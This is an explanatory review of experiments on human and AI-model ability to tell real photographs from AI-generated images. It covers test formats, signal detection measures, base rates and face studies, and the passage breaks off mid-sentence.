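# Human ability to tell real from synthetic images, and what it means for victim identification, courts and oversight

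## What the experiments ask people to do and how answers are scored

A synthetic image is one made wholly or partly by a generative AI model. Many now look like photographs, and psychologists and computer scientists test how well people can tell them from real images, meaning photographs taken with a camera. The results matter to police officers who search abuse imagery for victims, courts that must decide whether a picture proves anything, and people whose job is to check what AI models produce. Published scores range from below 50% correct to about 85%, partly because image generators and viewers differ, and partly because researchers build their tests and count answers in different ways.

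### The generators

A generator is an AI model that produces images. Most of the older experiments used images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. One makes pictures, the other classifies pictures as real or generated, and the generated pictures improve as training continues. The best-known GANs are the StyleGAN series, which learned to generate faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of portraits from the photo site Flickr. A GAN can only produce the kind of picture it was trained on, and the user usually cannot ask for a particular person, pose or background. That is why so much of the older research concerns isolated faces of people who do not exist.

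Diffusion models, such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text description, so a user can ask for almost any scene. ChatGPT used to pass image requests to a separate diffusion model, DALL·E, but OpenAI and Google have since built image output into their general AI models. Users can now upload a photograph and ask for a new picture that resembles it, and researchers have relied heavily on this to build their tests.

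### One image, a pair, and a confidence rating

Most experiments show people one image at a time and ask whether it is real or synthetic. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had 1,664 adults judge 20 portraits each in this way and found 85% of the answers correct. The format is close to what people face outside the laboratory, but the result depends both on how well viewers see the difference and on which answer they favour when in doubt. Someone who hardly ever answers "synthetic" will catch few fakes, even if they are good at seeing the difference.

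In a pair-choice test, the viewer sees a real image and a synthetic one side by side and picks the fake. A tendency to answer "real" cannot affect the score, because one of the two images is always synthetic. Psychologists call this design a two-alternative forced choice, and *TRIG* (2026), a study of texture in generated images, traces it to Gustav Fechner's work in the 1860s.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed StyleGAN3 faces to separate groups of participants, either one at a time or paired with a real face. Untrained people from a recruitment website flagged 31% of the synthetic faces when they saw one face at a time, and picked the fake in 42% of pairs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 31% counts synthetic faces only, whereas a pair always includes a real face too.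 The group's other published statistics imply that participants also flagged about 46% of the real faces, which puts their overall score on single images a little above 40%, about the same as on pairs. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants did detect a difference between the two kinds of face, but they judged synthetic faces to be real more often than real ones, an effect psychologists call AI hyperrealism.

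Viewers forced to choose between two indistinguishable images must invent a preference. *TRIG* therefore let participants declare a tie. Allowing ties gives more faithful data but leaves fewer decisive answers to analyse.

Small changes of format can move the score a good deal, and so can the level that counts as guessing. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used the same celebrity pictures in three formats:

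- One image at a time, real or synthetic: 52% correct, where guessing gives 50%.
- The same image between two photographs that carried the label "real photograph": 58% correct, again against 50%.
- A line-up of three unlabelled images, in which one or none was synthetic: 41% correct, where picking at random among the four possible answers gives 25%.

Participants averaged 41% on the line-ups, but they would have scored 50% by answering "all real" every time, because half of the line-ups contained no synthetic image. Comparing the 41% with 25% is therefore misleading, as it makes the line-up result look like the best of the three.

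Many studies also ask participants how sure they are. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) had participants rate their certainty after every image, from 1 (guessing) to 7 (completely certain). These ratings do not affect the accuracy score, but they let researchers check calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Kim and Kim asked about confidence only once, after the last portrait, so their data can show whether confident people do better than hesitant ones, but not whether a person's surer answers are more often correct.

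Tan and colleagues also offered an "Unsure" button, and participants pressed it on 146 of 2,720 trials. The published accuracy of 64.8% excludes those trials. Counting them as wrong would lower it to about 61%.

### From answers to scores

Two proportions contain nearly all the information from a one-image test. The hit rate is the share of synthetic images that the judge calls synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of real images that the judge calls synthetic. Accuracy on real images is 100% minus the false alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and accuracy on real images.

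Studies average the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on synthetic ones because plain accuracy depends on the mix of images. Tan and colleagues tested several vision-language models, general AI models that take images and text and answer in text, on the same 200 real photographs and 1,200 synthetic ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 never labelled a real photograph as synthetic and correctly identified 32.2% of the synthetic ones, so its overall accuracy was 41.9% and its balanced accuracy was 66.1%. With 1,200 real photographs and 200 synthetic ones, the same error rates would have given an overall accuracy of about 90%.

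The extreme case is a judge who says "real" to everything. On a balanced test this judge scores 50%. On a set where 1% of the images are synthetic the same judge scores 99%, without having looked at a single one. (The share of synthetic images also determines how much a verdict of "synthetic" is worth, through Bayes' rule.)

Balanced accuracy still depends on both how well a viewer can tell real images from synthetic ones and how readily the viewer answers "synthetic". Signal detection theory measures the two separately. It assumes that each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence of being synthetic, and that the viewer answers "synthetic" when the evidence passes a personal cut-off. The evidence from real images follows a bell curve, and the evidence from synthetic images follows another of the same width, centred higher if the viewer can see any difference. The theory uses a function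 called z, where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two curves:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means that the viewer has the two kinds of image the wrong way round. The criterion, c, locates the viewer's cut-off:

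c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

When c = 0, the cut-off lies midway between the curves. A positive c means the viewer wants more evidence before saying "synthetic" and so leans towards "real". A negative c means the opposite.

The 136 lay participants of Tan and colleagues make a convenient example. They judged photographs of the kind that turn up in civil disputes, such as damaged goods, spoiled food and receipts. Their hit rate was 65.4% and their false alarm rate 35.8%. From a normal table, z(65.4%) is about 0.396 and z(35.8%) is about −0.364, so

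d′ = 0.396 − (−0.364) = 0.76

c = −½ (0.396 − 0.364) = −0.02

These people could distinguish real from synthetic images, but only weakly, and as a group they had almost no bias toward either answer. Their balanced accuracy of 64.8% is what an unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.76 should get. Asking them to be more or less suspicious would trade one kind of error for the other without raising their balanced accuracy.

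A strong leaning toward one answer lowers balanced accuracy but not d′. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 vision-language models the portraits from Kim and Kim's experiment. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 synthetic portraits but also flagged 22.7% of the real ones. Its d′ was 3.41, against roughly 2.3 for people in their twenties, but its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, about the same as their 88.5%. Its c was −0.97, a strong leaning toward answering "synthetic". A neutral judge with the same d′ would have reached a balanced accuracy of about 96%.

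A perfect score would make d′ infinite, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is to add half an answer to each count before calculating the proportions. Someone who correctly identifies all ten real and ten synthetic images in a session then gets a d′ of 3.38, the maximum for a session of that length. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from 198 images, so the maximum possible d′ is higher.

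Pair choice does not produce separate hits and false alarms, so researchers calculate d′ from the proportion correct, as √2 × z(proportion correct). The √2 reflects the fact that the viewer has two images to compare. At equal sensitivity, people therefore score higher on pairs than on single images. For example, a d′ of 0.76 means about 65% correct on single images and about 70% on pairs.

The sign of c depends on which kind of image the researchers treat as the signal. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, treated real faces as the signal and reported a c of −0.24, which means participants leaned towards answering "real". If they had treated synthetic faces as the signal, c would have been +0.24 and d′ would have been the same.

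### Design choices that move the result

Studies differ in how they choose their test images. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, made over 3,000 synthetic images and kept the 450 that looked most like photographs. They later reran 39 of the same text prompts and used every image produced. The hand-picked images were harder to identify as synthetic than 84% of the unpicked ones. The researchers also dropped from their main analysis every image that more than 90% of viewers had judged correctly, which removed 68 synthetic images and only 4 real ones. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used 120 deliberately difficult images and found an average accuracy of 54%. Tan and colleagues used the first image each generator produced. Hand-picked images are a fair stand-in for those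 of a forger with time to choose, but a poor one for most synthetic images that people come across.

**Matching real and synthetic images.** If the real images are snapshots and the synthetic ones look like studio work, viewers can tell them apart by polish alone. To prevent this, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) used 50 pairs of images, balanced across portraits, full-body shots, posed groups and candid groups. Each pair had a real and a synthetic image that fit the same description.

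Researchers can match real and synthetic images on colour and sharpness as well as content. In a separate experiment on invented faces, Kramer and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a counterpart to each of 96 FFHQ photographs, then adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each synthetic face by hand until it resembled its partner. Participants got 43% right. Kim and Kim also had generators imitate FFHQ portraits but left the results largely unedited, and their participants got 85% right with newer generators. The hand-editing may account for some of this gap. In Kim and Kim's data, people who relied on texture and a painting-like look scored higher, and added blur would weaken those cues. But the two studies also differed in their participants, generators and practice trials, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the editing.

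Nearly all participants know that fakes are present, because they are asked to identify them. Ivory and colleagues argue that this makes people more alert than they are in ordinary life, so detection outside the laboratory is probably worse than the published scores. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where users examine suspect pictures together, also notes that earlier work typically relies on fixed images and explicit tasks. The size of the effect is hard to measure, since asking people whether a picture is fake already warns them. Warnings also don't push everyone in the same direction. Visitors to the public website that Kamali and colleagues used in 2025 at first called 63% of the images fake, a habit that faded after a few images, while the participants of Kramer and colleagues leaned clearly towards "real".

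Experiments differ in whether participants get feedback. Kramer and colleagues gave none, and Kim and Kim gave it only on four practice portraits. *What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises an experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid in which untrained participants scored 48.2% on real and GAN-made faces. Another group, trained on typical flaws and given feedback after every answer, scored 59%. Feedback can shift the criterion, c, as well as sensitivity. In the one-image task of Gray and colleagues, c was 0.34 for untrained recruits and almost exactly zero for a separate group who first saw examples of flawed faces and got feedback on ten practice images.

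Kamali and colleagues randomly varied viewing time in their 2025 experiment, and accuracy on synthetic images rose from 72% after one second to 82% after twenty. Kim and Kim's participants scored 3.65 percentage points higher on a computer than on a phone. Screen size cannot explain why they scored higher than Kramer and colleagues' participants, because four in five of them used a phone and Kramer and colleagues excluded phone users.

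## Base rates: how the share of fakes changes what a judgment is worth

In most of these experiments, people see as many synthetic images as real ones. Outside the laboratory the mix could be almost anything, and it strongly affects how much anyone should trust a verdict. The base rate is the share of synthetic images among all the images that a person or program judges. The predictive value of a "synthetic" verdict is the chance that an image given that verdict really is synthetic.

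### From a verdict to a probability

Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. If 20% of images are synthetic, the odds that a randomly chosen one is synthetic are 20 to 80, or 0.25. After a judge calls it synthetic, the odds become

odds after = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

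For the lay participants of Tan and colleagues, with their hit rate of 65.4% and false alarm rate of 35.8%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.83, so a verdict of "synthetic" from one of them not quite doubles the odds, whatever the odds were before. This is how it works out for 10,000 images:

| Base rate | Synthetic images flagged | Real images flagged | Chance that a flagged image is synthetic | Chance that an unflagged image is synthetic |
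| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,270 | 1,790 | 65% | 35% |
| 20% | 1,308 | 2,864 | 31% | 12% |
| 1% | 65 | 3,544 | 2% | 0.5% |

The judges are equally good in every row. In the last row they still catch about two thirds of the synthetic images, but they also flag 3,544 genuine photographs because the set contains so many. The 0.5% in the bottom right corner is low mostly because the figure was only 1% before anyone judged the images.

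Base rates affect detection software in the same way. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector, AIDE-PROGAN, with an ensemble of several detectors. When 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alerts are correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. At low base rates, the false alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate. Halving the false alarm rate doubles the likelihood ratio, but a person who already catches 65% of fakes can't double their hit rate.

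### Why more judges help less than they should

Asking several people helps if their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on an image tells you nothing about whether the next person will make it too. Each further verdict of "synthetic" then multiplies the odds by 1.83 again. Getting from 1% to 95% means raising the odds from 1/99 to 19, a factor of 1,881, and it takes 13 agreeing judges to get there. (Twelve reach 93%.)

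All 13 judges have to say "synthetic", though, and with a hit rate of 65.4% that would happen for only about one synthetic image in 250. Each "real" verdict roughly cancels one "synthetic" verdict, so a divided panel needs about 13 more "synthetic" verdicts than "real" ones. For a typical synthetic image, that takes around 42 independent judges.

Judges also share errors. Tan and colleagues' participants called 51.3% of real receipts synthetic and correctly identified 48.5% of the images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, one of the strongest generators. A larger panel wouldn't help with a typical image of either kind.

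Even a few real photographs that look synthetic limit how reliable any panel's verdict of "synthetic" can be. Suppose that one real photograph in 100 looks synthetic to practically everyone, perhaps because of heavy retouching. Among 10,000 images, 1% of them synthetic, every panel member will flag those 99 real photographs and at most 100 synthetic images. A unanimous verdict of "synthetic" is then right about half the time at best, regardless of the panel's size.

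### What people do when fakes are rare

So far I've held the judges' hit rate and false alarm rate fixed while changing the share of fakes. In practice, people's rates change with that share, but there is limited evidence on how. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the share of synthetic images in a set of still pictures. The closest test used video.

*Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) reports an experiment in which people judged whether silent 12-second clips of a single face were genuine or deepfakes with manipulated faces. The researchers left out fakes with glaring flaws and fakes they could not tell from the original. About 180 people took part in each condition, and they learned after every answer whether they were right. Half of the clips were fake in the baseline condition,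 and one in five was fake in the low-prevalence condition. Three other conditions kept the even split but cut viewing to two seconds, compressed the video heavily, or had viewers count digits at the same time. Each person judged 100 clips, except in the digit-counting condition, which used 50 because doing both tasks at once was hard.

| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
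| Baseline, half fake | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| One in five fake | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Two-second viewing | 65% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Counting digits | 67% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Heavy compression | 66% | 40% | about 0.7 | −0.08 |

(The published appendix has a d′ of 4.57 for compressed video, which must be a misprint. The hit and false alarm rates imply about 0.7.)

Making fakes rare lowered the hit rate more than anything else did, from 73.3% to 54.8%. Haste, distraction and poor video quality all lowered sensitivity, whereas rarity left sensitivity statistically unchanged but shifted the criterion, making viewers more cautious about saying "fake".

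That caution was reasonable. When 20% of the images are fake, the viewers' actual error rates make a judgment of "fake" correct about 46% of the time, compared with about 39% if they had kept their baseline habits. But it also led them to miss nearly half of the fakes.

### The best cut-off, and what errors cost

Signal detection theory says how far they should have moved. Put zero midway between the two bell curves, so that evidence from real images centres on −d′/2 and evidence from synthetic images on +d′/2. For an image whose evidence has the value x, the likelihood ratio is the height of the synthetic curve divided by the height of the real one, which works out as e^(d′x). A judge who wants as many right answers as possible should say "synthetic" whenever the odds, after taking this evidence into account, are better than even. With a base rate of p, that means whenever

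e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p) > 1

Solving for x gives the best cut-off:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When half of the images are synthetic the logarithm is zero and the best cut-off lies in the middle. With p = 0.2 and a d′ of 1.29, c should be 1.07, which implies a hit rate of about 33% and a false alarm rate of about 4%. The participants of Josephs and colleagues stopped at 0.48, less than halfway. The effect on overall accuracy at that base rate is a little embarrassing for them:

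- With the best cut-off, a viewer would get about 83% right.
- Someone who said "real" every time would get 80%.
- The participants got about 78%.
- With the cut-off from the baseline condition they would have got about 72%.

When fakes are rare, the best cut-off moves further for weaker judges. Tan and colleagues' lay participants had a d′ of 0.76. If 1% of images were fake, their best cut-off would be about six standard deviations from the midpoint between the real and fake distributions, so in practice they would be most accurate if they called every image real.

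Nobody would hire an image checker on those terms, because accuracy counts the two kinds of error as equally bad. If they aren't, the formula needs one more term:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] / d′

At a base rate of 20%, if missing a fake is four times as bad as flagging a real image, the two factors cancel out and the best cut-off is back in the middle. Josephs and colleagues' participants set their cut-offs about where someone would if they considered a miss roughly twice as bad as a false alarm. I doubt they were weighing how bad each error was, because the researchers paid a flat hourly rate and errors didn't affect their pay. They may just have adjusted too little for the base rate.

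The relative harm of the two errors can also push the other way. Suppose a viewer has a d′ of 1.29 and sees an even mix of images, and that wrongly flagging a real image is ten times as bad as missing a synthetic one, as it may well be for police officers looking for real children in abuse imagery. The best cut-off is then about 1.8, at which the viewer catches only 13% of the synthetic images but has a false alarm rate below 1%. A low hit rate may therefore reflect sensible priorities as much as a poor ability to tell the images apart, and one can't tell which without knowing d′ and how harmful each error is.

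### Majority verdicts and the mix people learn from

Josephs and colleagues also took the most common answer for each clip as the group's verdict. It was correct for 84% of clips in the baseline condition and 82% when one in five was fake, so groups seemed to withstand the change far better than individuals did. But if four fifths of the clips in that condition were real, as the design suggests, a group that called everything real would have scored 80%, so I'd be careful with the 82%. The researchers called this analysis exploratory and did not give separate figures for real and fake clips.

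A study of a different kind of image gives a reason for doubt. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous "blast" cells. The students knew the proportion of blasts before each block of trials. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and majority verdicts missed more of them as the group grew from one person to seven.

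If each judge is right with probability q, and the judges err independently, a majority of three is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is smaller than q whenever q is below one half. Taking a majority therefore amplifies whatever most people already think. Josephs and colleagues' viewers still caught 55% of fakes when one clip in five was fake, which is slightly above the one-half threshold, but their detection rate might well fall below it if only one clip in a hundred were fake.

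Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels, and the researchers varied the share of blasts among the other images, on which workers got feedback. Workers missed fewer blasts when half of the feedback images were blasts than when 20% were. Asking workers for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and correcting the pooled probabilities for systematic bias improved the results further. So where synthetic images are rare, it might help to include many of them in the practice examples.

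I would be cautious about applying this to synthetic images. The intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues trained saw 50 synthetic images and only 7 real ones during the training session. Afterwards, their d′ rose by 0.36, while their criterion moved by −0.12, which was not a statistically significant change. But the analysts finished training before they took the second test, whereas the DiagnosUs workers kept getting feedback as they worked.

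People's own accounts of which way they lean aren't much of a guide to how they judge images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one group judged everyday scenes and another judged more specialised ones, and the images included copies that had passed through the internet or been re-digitised. Asked which way they lean when undecided, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the other chose "AI-generated". Yet the two groups caught only 58% and 40% of the synthetic images, with overall accuracies of 69% and 60%. Both must have scored higher on the real images than on the synthetic ones, as people who lean towards "real" do.

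### Viewers who don't know that a fake is coming

Someone scrolling through pictures for fun has probably not considered any base rate. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested what such viewers notice, again with video. They showed 1,093 people in the UK five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw five genuine clips, and a second saw four of these and a well-known deepfake by a visual effects artist. Afterwards they asked both groups whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. Among those who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only genuine clips.

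The question didn't mention fakes, so viewers may have been reporting other oddities. In both groups, the clip that most people singled out was genuine. Younger viewers and people who had already heard of deepfakes reported something odd more often, whether or not the clips included a fake, so they were more suspicious in general but no better at spotting the fake.

A third group saw the same clips as the second, after a warning that at least one of the five was a deepfake, which in effect gave them a base rate of 20% or more. Of this group, 78.4% failed to pick out the deepfake and only the deepfake. That figure includes the 45% who ticked more than one clip, some of whom presumably ticked the deepfake as well, so it is not the share of people whom the fake fooled. The words "at least one" had given them good reason to think there might be several. Among those who chose a single clip, 39.3%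 chose the right one, about twice what guessing would give. Getting all five clips right is also hard, since a person who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time, independently, does so only 12% of the time.

These viewers had some ability to spot the deepfake, but the warning didn't make their detection reliable, and it led many of them to distrust genuine clips. Lewis and colleagues point out that if people do no better than guessing, Bayes' rule leaves them with exactly the belief they started with. They would have to rely on someone else to tell them what is fake. The experiment used a single, unusually polished deepfake of one very famous man, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other fakes, especially to still images.

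### How common synthetic images are

All of this would be more useful if anyone knew the base rate. Measuring it runs into the problem that the measurement is supposed to solve, since somebody or something has to decide which images are synthetic. Tan and colleagues' lay judges would flag 36% of the images in a collection where 1% were synthetic, and anyone who reported the raw count would be out by a factor of 36. If the error rates are known, there is a correction:

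true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

Researchers who study text have begun to adjust for this. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. For the years before commercial language models, its corrected estimate is low, as it should be, while the detector's uncorrected estimate is substantially higher.

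The most cited figures for images are raw counts. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify images from posts about the 2024 US election, and it labelled 12.3% of them AI-generated. On a test set of 1,200 synthetic and 1,200 other images, the model had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of flagged images that are truly synthetic, so quite different error rates can produce the same score. If the model caught every synthetic image and wrongly flagged about 8% of the others, the true share was about 4%. If it raised no false alarms and missed about 8% of synthetic images, the true share was about 13%. This range assumes that GPT-4o did as well on election posts as on the test images.

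Researchers can also estimate the share of fakes by having people code posts by hand. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected image and video posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and hand-coded 500 of them. Realistic fakes that a viewer could take for genuine made up 11% of the 400 posts found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and 32% of the 100 found with terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". The coders counted a post only if they saw clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI carried the platform's own AI label. The sample depends on the search terms and mixes images with video, and Rijsbosch and colleagues caution against reading the figures as platform-wide rates.

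The share of fakes varies greatly by source. Two studies of Twitter profile pictures published in 2024, before the current generators, found hardly any synthetic faces. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), a detector flagged 7,723 of about 15 million pictures, or 0.052%. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024) estimates a lower bound of 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts, after two of the researchers checked the software's candidates by eye. If a lay judge with a likelihood ratio of 1.83 had called one of those profile pictures synthetic, they would have been right about one time in a thousand.

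At the high end, the software company Kapwing classified 59% of the videos that TikTok showed to new accounts in May 2026 as AI-made, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. This is a vendor's figure for videos, not images, and it relies on a subjective definition. If it were the right base rate, the same lay verdict would be correct 72% of the time.

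The share of fakes is different again among images that people report, because people don't report images at random. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers about 66,000 image posts on X that volunteers in the Community Notes programme had labelled misleading. Of these, 16.3% involved AI-generated images, 23.3% involved edited images, and 60.2% were authentic pictures with a false caption or context. A moderator who checks only whether a picture is synthetic will therefore pass most of the misleading ones, however accurate the checks are. AI-generated images were about one and a half times as common among the most viral 1% of posts as in the whole collection, so the base rate for what a typical viewer sees may be higher than a count of posts suggests.

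## Laboratory experiments on faces and scenes

Any calculation with base rates needs a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and the best-documented ones come from experiments with recruited participants. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, pooled 56 papers in which 86,155 people judged "deepfakes", meaning any AI-generated content that people could take for real. They included only studies with high-quality fakes. Their results by medium were:

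| Medium | Pooled accuracy | Interval | Results pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Diel and colleagues call all of these chance-level performance because every interval includes 50%, but that is weak evidence that people perform at chance. The audio interval is consistent with people being usually wrong or fairly good, so eight results were too few to settle much. The image interval is narrower but still includes a useful level of skill.

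The meta-analysis also estimates the odds of detecting a fake at 0.64, which means people detected about 39% of fakes. If the tests had equal numbers of real and fake items, the overall accuracy of 55.5% would imply about 72% accuracy on real items. This is a rough inference, since the two estimates draw on slightly different sets of results, but it fits a general tendency to answer "real".

A newer meta-analysis covers only still pictures of faces. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 51 experiments with 13,197 participants. They found 56.1% accuracy, which they report as above chance, and higher accuracy on real faces than on synthetic ones. The two meta-analyses reach different headline conclusions, but their estimates for images are only three points apart. Stockner and colleagues probably had a better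 chance of detecting a small effect because they had more experiments on a single kind of picture.

They also found large differences between studies, which depended on publication year, study quality, the type of fake and how people gave their answers. *Is this real?* (2026) likewise cites some still-face studies at chance and others between 60% and 65%. Averaging such different results doesn't predict the next one very well. Seeing what changes when researchers keep part of the test fixed is more informative, and several experiments on faces come close to doing that.

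### The same photographs, different fakes

The series begins with Nightingale and Farid (2022), *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. They selected 400 faces generated by the GAN StyleGAN2, balanced by gender and across four ethnic groups, all with plain backgrounds and no obvious flaws. They matched each one with a real face from the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ. To do this, they used a neural network to turn each face into a list of 4,096 numbers, compared the lists to find the closest matches, and picked one of these by eye based on posture, expression and accessories.

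The 48.2% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from 315 people who each judged 128 of these 800 faces, and the 59% with training and feedback comes from another 219 people. Nightingale says in Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing* that participants overwhelmingly identified some of the fakes, despite the low overall scores.

In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) reused 16 of these pairs in a survey of the United States, Germany and China. A panel company recruited 3,002 people in 2022, using quotas for each country, and each person judged only images, only audio or only text. The researchers dropped people who finished unusually quickly or slowly, or who gave every item the same rating, which left 2,609. Accuracy on images was 48.6% in the United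 States, 45.9% in Germany and 49.9% in China.

The countries differed more in their bias toward answering "human" than in their ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Americans rated 74% of the real faces and 78% of the synthetic ones as human, while Chinese participants did so for 61% of each. Both groups were therefore close to 50% accurate, but the Americans would miss more fakes and mistake fewer real faces for fakes. The sample is large and varied, but every participant saw the same 32 pictures, so the survey is strong evidence about how people respond to those StyleGAN2 faces and no evidence about later generators.

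In *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, Alexis McGuire and colleagues (2026) kept the real and StyleGAN2 faces and added 400 made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, again removing pictures with obvious flaws. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 people judged 96 faces and got 58.4% right. Participants found the Firefly faces less realistic than the older StyleGAN2 ones.

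Ivory and colleagues then used Firefly faces alone. In their preregistered experiment, 172 people aged 18 to 30 each saw 20 real and 20 synthetic faces for 2.75 seconds apiece, and they got 65.5% right. They accepted about 74% of the real faces and caught about 57% of the synthetic ones. (The published figures for faces "classified as real", 36.8% and 21.3%, are shares of all 40 trials, so they need doubling.)

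In the last experiment in the series, Kramer and colleagues matched ChatGPT faces by hand to 96 photographs from Nightingale and Farid's set. Accuracy fell back below chance, to 43%.

| Experiment | Synthetic faces | Participants | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | 315 | 48.2% |
| Frank and colleagues | 16 of the same StyleGAN2 faces | about 870, in three countries | 46% to 50% |
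| McGuire and colleagues | StyleGAN2 and Firefly | 169 | 58.4% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Firefly | 172 | 65.5% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT with DALL·E, matched by hand | 110 | 43% |

All five drew their real faces from the same pool of 400 photographs, so the real pictures can't explain much of the spread. Training data may explain why Firefly's faces were easier to spot than StyleGAN2's, even though Firefly is a newer and more capable kind of model. StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ, the collection that supplied the real photographs, so its output shares their framing, lighting and general look. Adobe trained Firefly on stock pictures and openly licensed images, so a Firefly face may stand out among FFHQ's Flickr portraits because it resembles a stock photo, even if it would pass as real on a company website.

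The ChatGPT result fits this account. When synthetic faces were matched to Flickr portraits, viewers did not have the advantage that Ivory and colleagues' participants had. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Ivory and colleagues' participants were all young, saw eight labelled examples first and practised with feedback. Nobody has tested this account directly by showing the same viewers Firefly and StyleGAN2 faces, each among stock portraits and among Flickr portraits.

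One experiment removed most of these stylistic differences and still found some ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, took real faces from a research database and matching ones from a commercial generator, converted them to greyscale and cropped them to an oval without hair or background. Their 54 participants correctly classified 64.9% of the synthetic faces and 64.7% of the real ones, and showed no bias toward either answer. When asked how they decided, two thirds mentioned skin texture and other surface cues. However, the participants had already seen each face twice in earlier parts of the experiment, and all the faces were white and expressionless, so people might score differently on a more varied set of faces they were seeing for the first time.

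### Real faces that look fake

Kramer and colleagues reused Nightingale and Farid's photographs, so they could check whether different people misjudge the same real faces. For each of the 96 photographs, they compared the share of participants who called it real in the two experiments. The correlation was 0.66, although the experiments were published about three years apart and used different participants and synthetic faces from different generators.

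So a real photograph has a fairly stable tendency to look fake, which is one source of the shared errors that limit panels of judges. The correlation also shows that people who score below 50% are responding consistently to something in the picture rather than answering at random, but that feature is a poor guide to whether the picture is a real photograph.

It is still unclear what that something is. One popular idea is that synthetic faces look real because they are closer to the average human face. This would help explain AI hyperrealism, which Miller, Steward and colleagues reported for white faces in *AI Hyperrealism*. In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, Ivory and Nightingale (2026) tested the idea on the 1,200 faces from McGuire and colleagues' collection. They located 478 landmarks on each face and measured how far the face was from the average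 real face of the same gender and ethnic group.

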